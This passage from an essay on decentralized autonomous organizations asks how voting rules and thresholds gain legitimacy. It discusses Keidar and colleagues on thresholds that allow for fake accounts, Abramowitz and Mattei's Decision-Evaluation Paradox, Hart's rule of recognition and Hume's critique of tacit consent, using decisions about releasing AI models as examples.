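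In the opening example, however, the *h*-rule gives the same results as before, so the outcome still depends on the starting threshold. If the threshold starts at 50%, the 40 members who want two-thirds are too few to raise it at all. If it starts at two-thirds, the 60 who want 50% are too few to lower it.

Keidar and colleagues do offer a reason for choosing a particular starting threshold. If up to *f* of *n* accounts might be fake or faulty, they set it at

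(n + f) / 2n

With 100 accounts and up to 20 fakes, the threshold comes to 60%. Any winning side then has at least 61 votes. At least 41 of those must come from the 80 real members, which is a majority of them. This is a much better reason to choose 60% than convention, but somebody still has to estimate the number of fakes.

Membership raises the boundary problem again. A newcomer must agree to join and win more votes than the threshold from existing members, so outsiders have no vote on their own admission. As written, the same test applies to keeping a member. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 of 100 members could therefore expel somebody by voting no, which is strange in a system that otherwise favours the status quo.

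The regress ends with the founders, who sign the first constitution, and with the designers of the software. Members can't yet amend the amendment procedure, which Keidar and colleagues leave for future work. This arrangement is reasonable for a club or a neighbourhood, where anyone who dislikes the constitution can start another community with different founders. It is harder to defend for a single DAO that claims to act for everybody.

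### Agreeing on what a decision must satisfy

People who disagree about voting rules may agree on what a good decision requires. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, propose a framework in which people state conditions, or axioms, that a decision should meet. A condition can concern the ballots, the rule, the outcome or a combination of these. For example, "the rule must treat voters equally" concerns the rule, while "no option may win if there is another that everyone prefers" concerns both the outcome and the ballots. A DAO could then look for decisions that meet as many members' conditions as possible.

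A group can sometimes choose an outcome without agreeing on a rule. The philosopher Franz Dietrich proposed in 2005 that each person name the rule they consider right, which then counts as one vote for the outcome that rule produces. In the earlier example of 20 people deciding what to do with an AI model, plurality elected A, while both the Borda count and a Condorcet method elected C. If eight people named plurality, six the Borda count and six a Condorcet method, C would win by 12 to 8, even though plurality was the most popular rule.

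This works less well if people care about the rule itself as well as the outcome. One of Abramowitz and Mattei's abstract examples could apply to three members deciding whether to release a model. Member 1 accepts any decision that matches the ballots, however the DAO reached it. Member 2 accepts only a fixed policy of releasing, and member 3 accepts only a fixed policy of waiting. The table shows how many of the three would accept each decision:

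| Rule | If the ballots favour release | If the ballots favour waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 2 | 1 |
| Follow the ballots | 1 | 1 |
| Always wait | 1 | 2 |

A DAO that wants the widest acceptance would choose "always release" when the ballots favour release and "always wait" when they favour waiting. But it would then be following the ballots, a rule that only member 1 accepts. Telling member 2 that the DAO had a fixed policy of releasing would be deceptive, because it would have waited if the ballots had been different. Abramowitz and Mattei call the underlying problem the Decision-Evaluation Paradox, in which a group can use a condition to make every decision and still end up with a rule whose decisions violate that condition.

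Combining people's conditions also requires a rule. Seeking the widest acceptance is itself a kind of vote, because it gives each person's condition equal weight and picks the decision with the most approvals. Someone who thinks certain rights should come first, however many people approve, has good reason to reject that rule.

### Legitimacy without an earlier vote

If a rule needed approval from an earlier vote to be legitimate, no rule would be legitimate, because the first vote would have had no approved rule to follow. Yet people live under founding rules that nobody properly ratified, and many have good reasons to accept them.

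The United States is an example. Its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to approve any amendment. The framers of the present Constitution ignored this rule and declared that approval by nine of the thirteen states would bring the new document into force among those nine. Rhode Island joined only in 1790, after the new government had started work. Most of the population had no vote on ratification. Americans who accept the Constitution today may do so because they value its protections or think replacing it would be worse, but rarely because of how their ancestors voted.

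In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that every legal system rests on an ultimate rule for recognizing what counts as law. This rule exists because officials use it and hold one another to it, not because a higher rule makes it valid. A DAO's first aggregation rule could gain its authority the same way. The regress shows that this authority can't come entirely from voting, but people can accept a rule because it is fair enough and they need some way to decide. The economist Nicolas Houy, whose work Koray and Slinko discuss, allows people to value rules for their own sake, so someone may oppose dictatorship even if the dictator would always give them what they want.

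A better test of legitimacy than acceptance is whether the people who lose under a rule can see a good reason for it, since people have also accepted kings out of habit or fear. Allowing for fake accounts is one such reason, and making irreversible changes harder to pass is another. These reasons narrow the choice but don't always leave only one option. If thresholds of 60% and two-thirds were both defensible, a DAO could publish the arguments for each and pick one by lot before anyone knew which proposals would come up. Whoever drew up the list of options would still have some influence, but they couldn't choose the rule to suit a particular result.

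People also have more reason to accept a rule if they can change it later. In the opening example, 60 members who dislike the two-thirds rule are stuck with it. The founders could give the rule an expiry date, which would remove the advantage it has from already being in force. But they would have to decide what happens if the members can't agree on a replacement, and anyone who prefers that fallback would have a reason to block agreement.

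Being able to change the rule helps only if the decisions made under it can also be reversed. If a DAO votes to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people will copy them within hours, and adopting a better rule the following year won't remove those copies. A vote to wait is easier to reverse, but not fully reversible, because in the meantime another developer may release something similar and people may die for lack of a treatment that the withheld model could have helped find.

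The freedom to leave is probably the strongest support for the rules of an ordinary DAO. Someone who dislikes how Uniswap counts votes can sell their tokens and use another exchange. Staying is some evidence that they accept the rules, but only if leaving is a realistic option. In 1748, David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to a government by not emigrating. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

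Whether people can avoid a DAO's decisions about AI by leaving depends on what it governs. If it sets the tone and opinions of one chatbot, people who dislike the result can use another. If it decides whether a company may deploy AI systems that replace most office workers, an office worker can leave the DAO and still lose their job. If it approves a system that could escape human control, people who never joined face the same danger as the members who voted for it.
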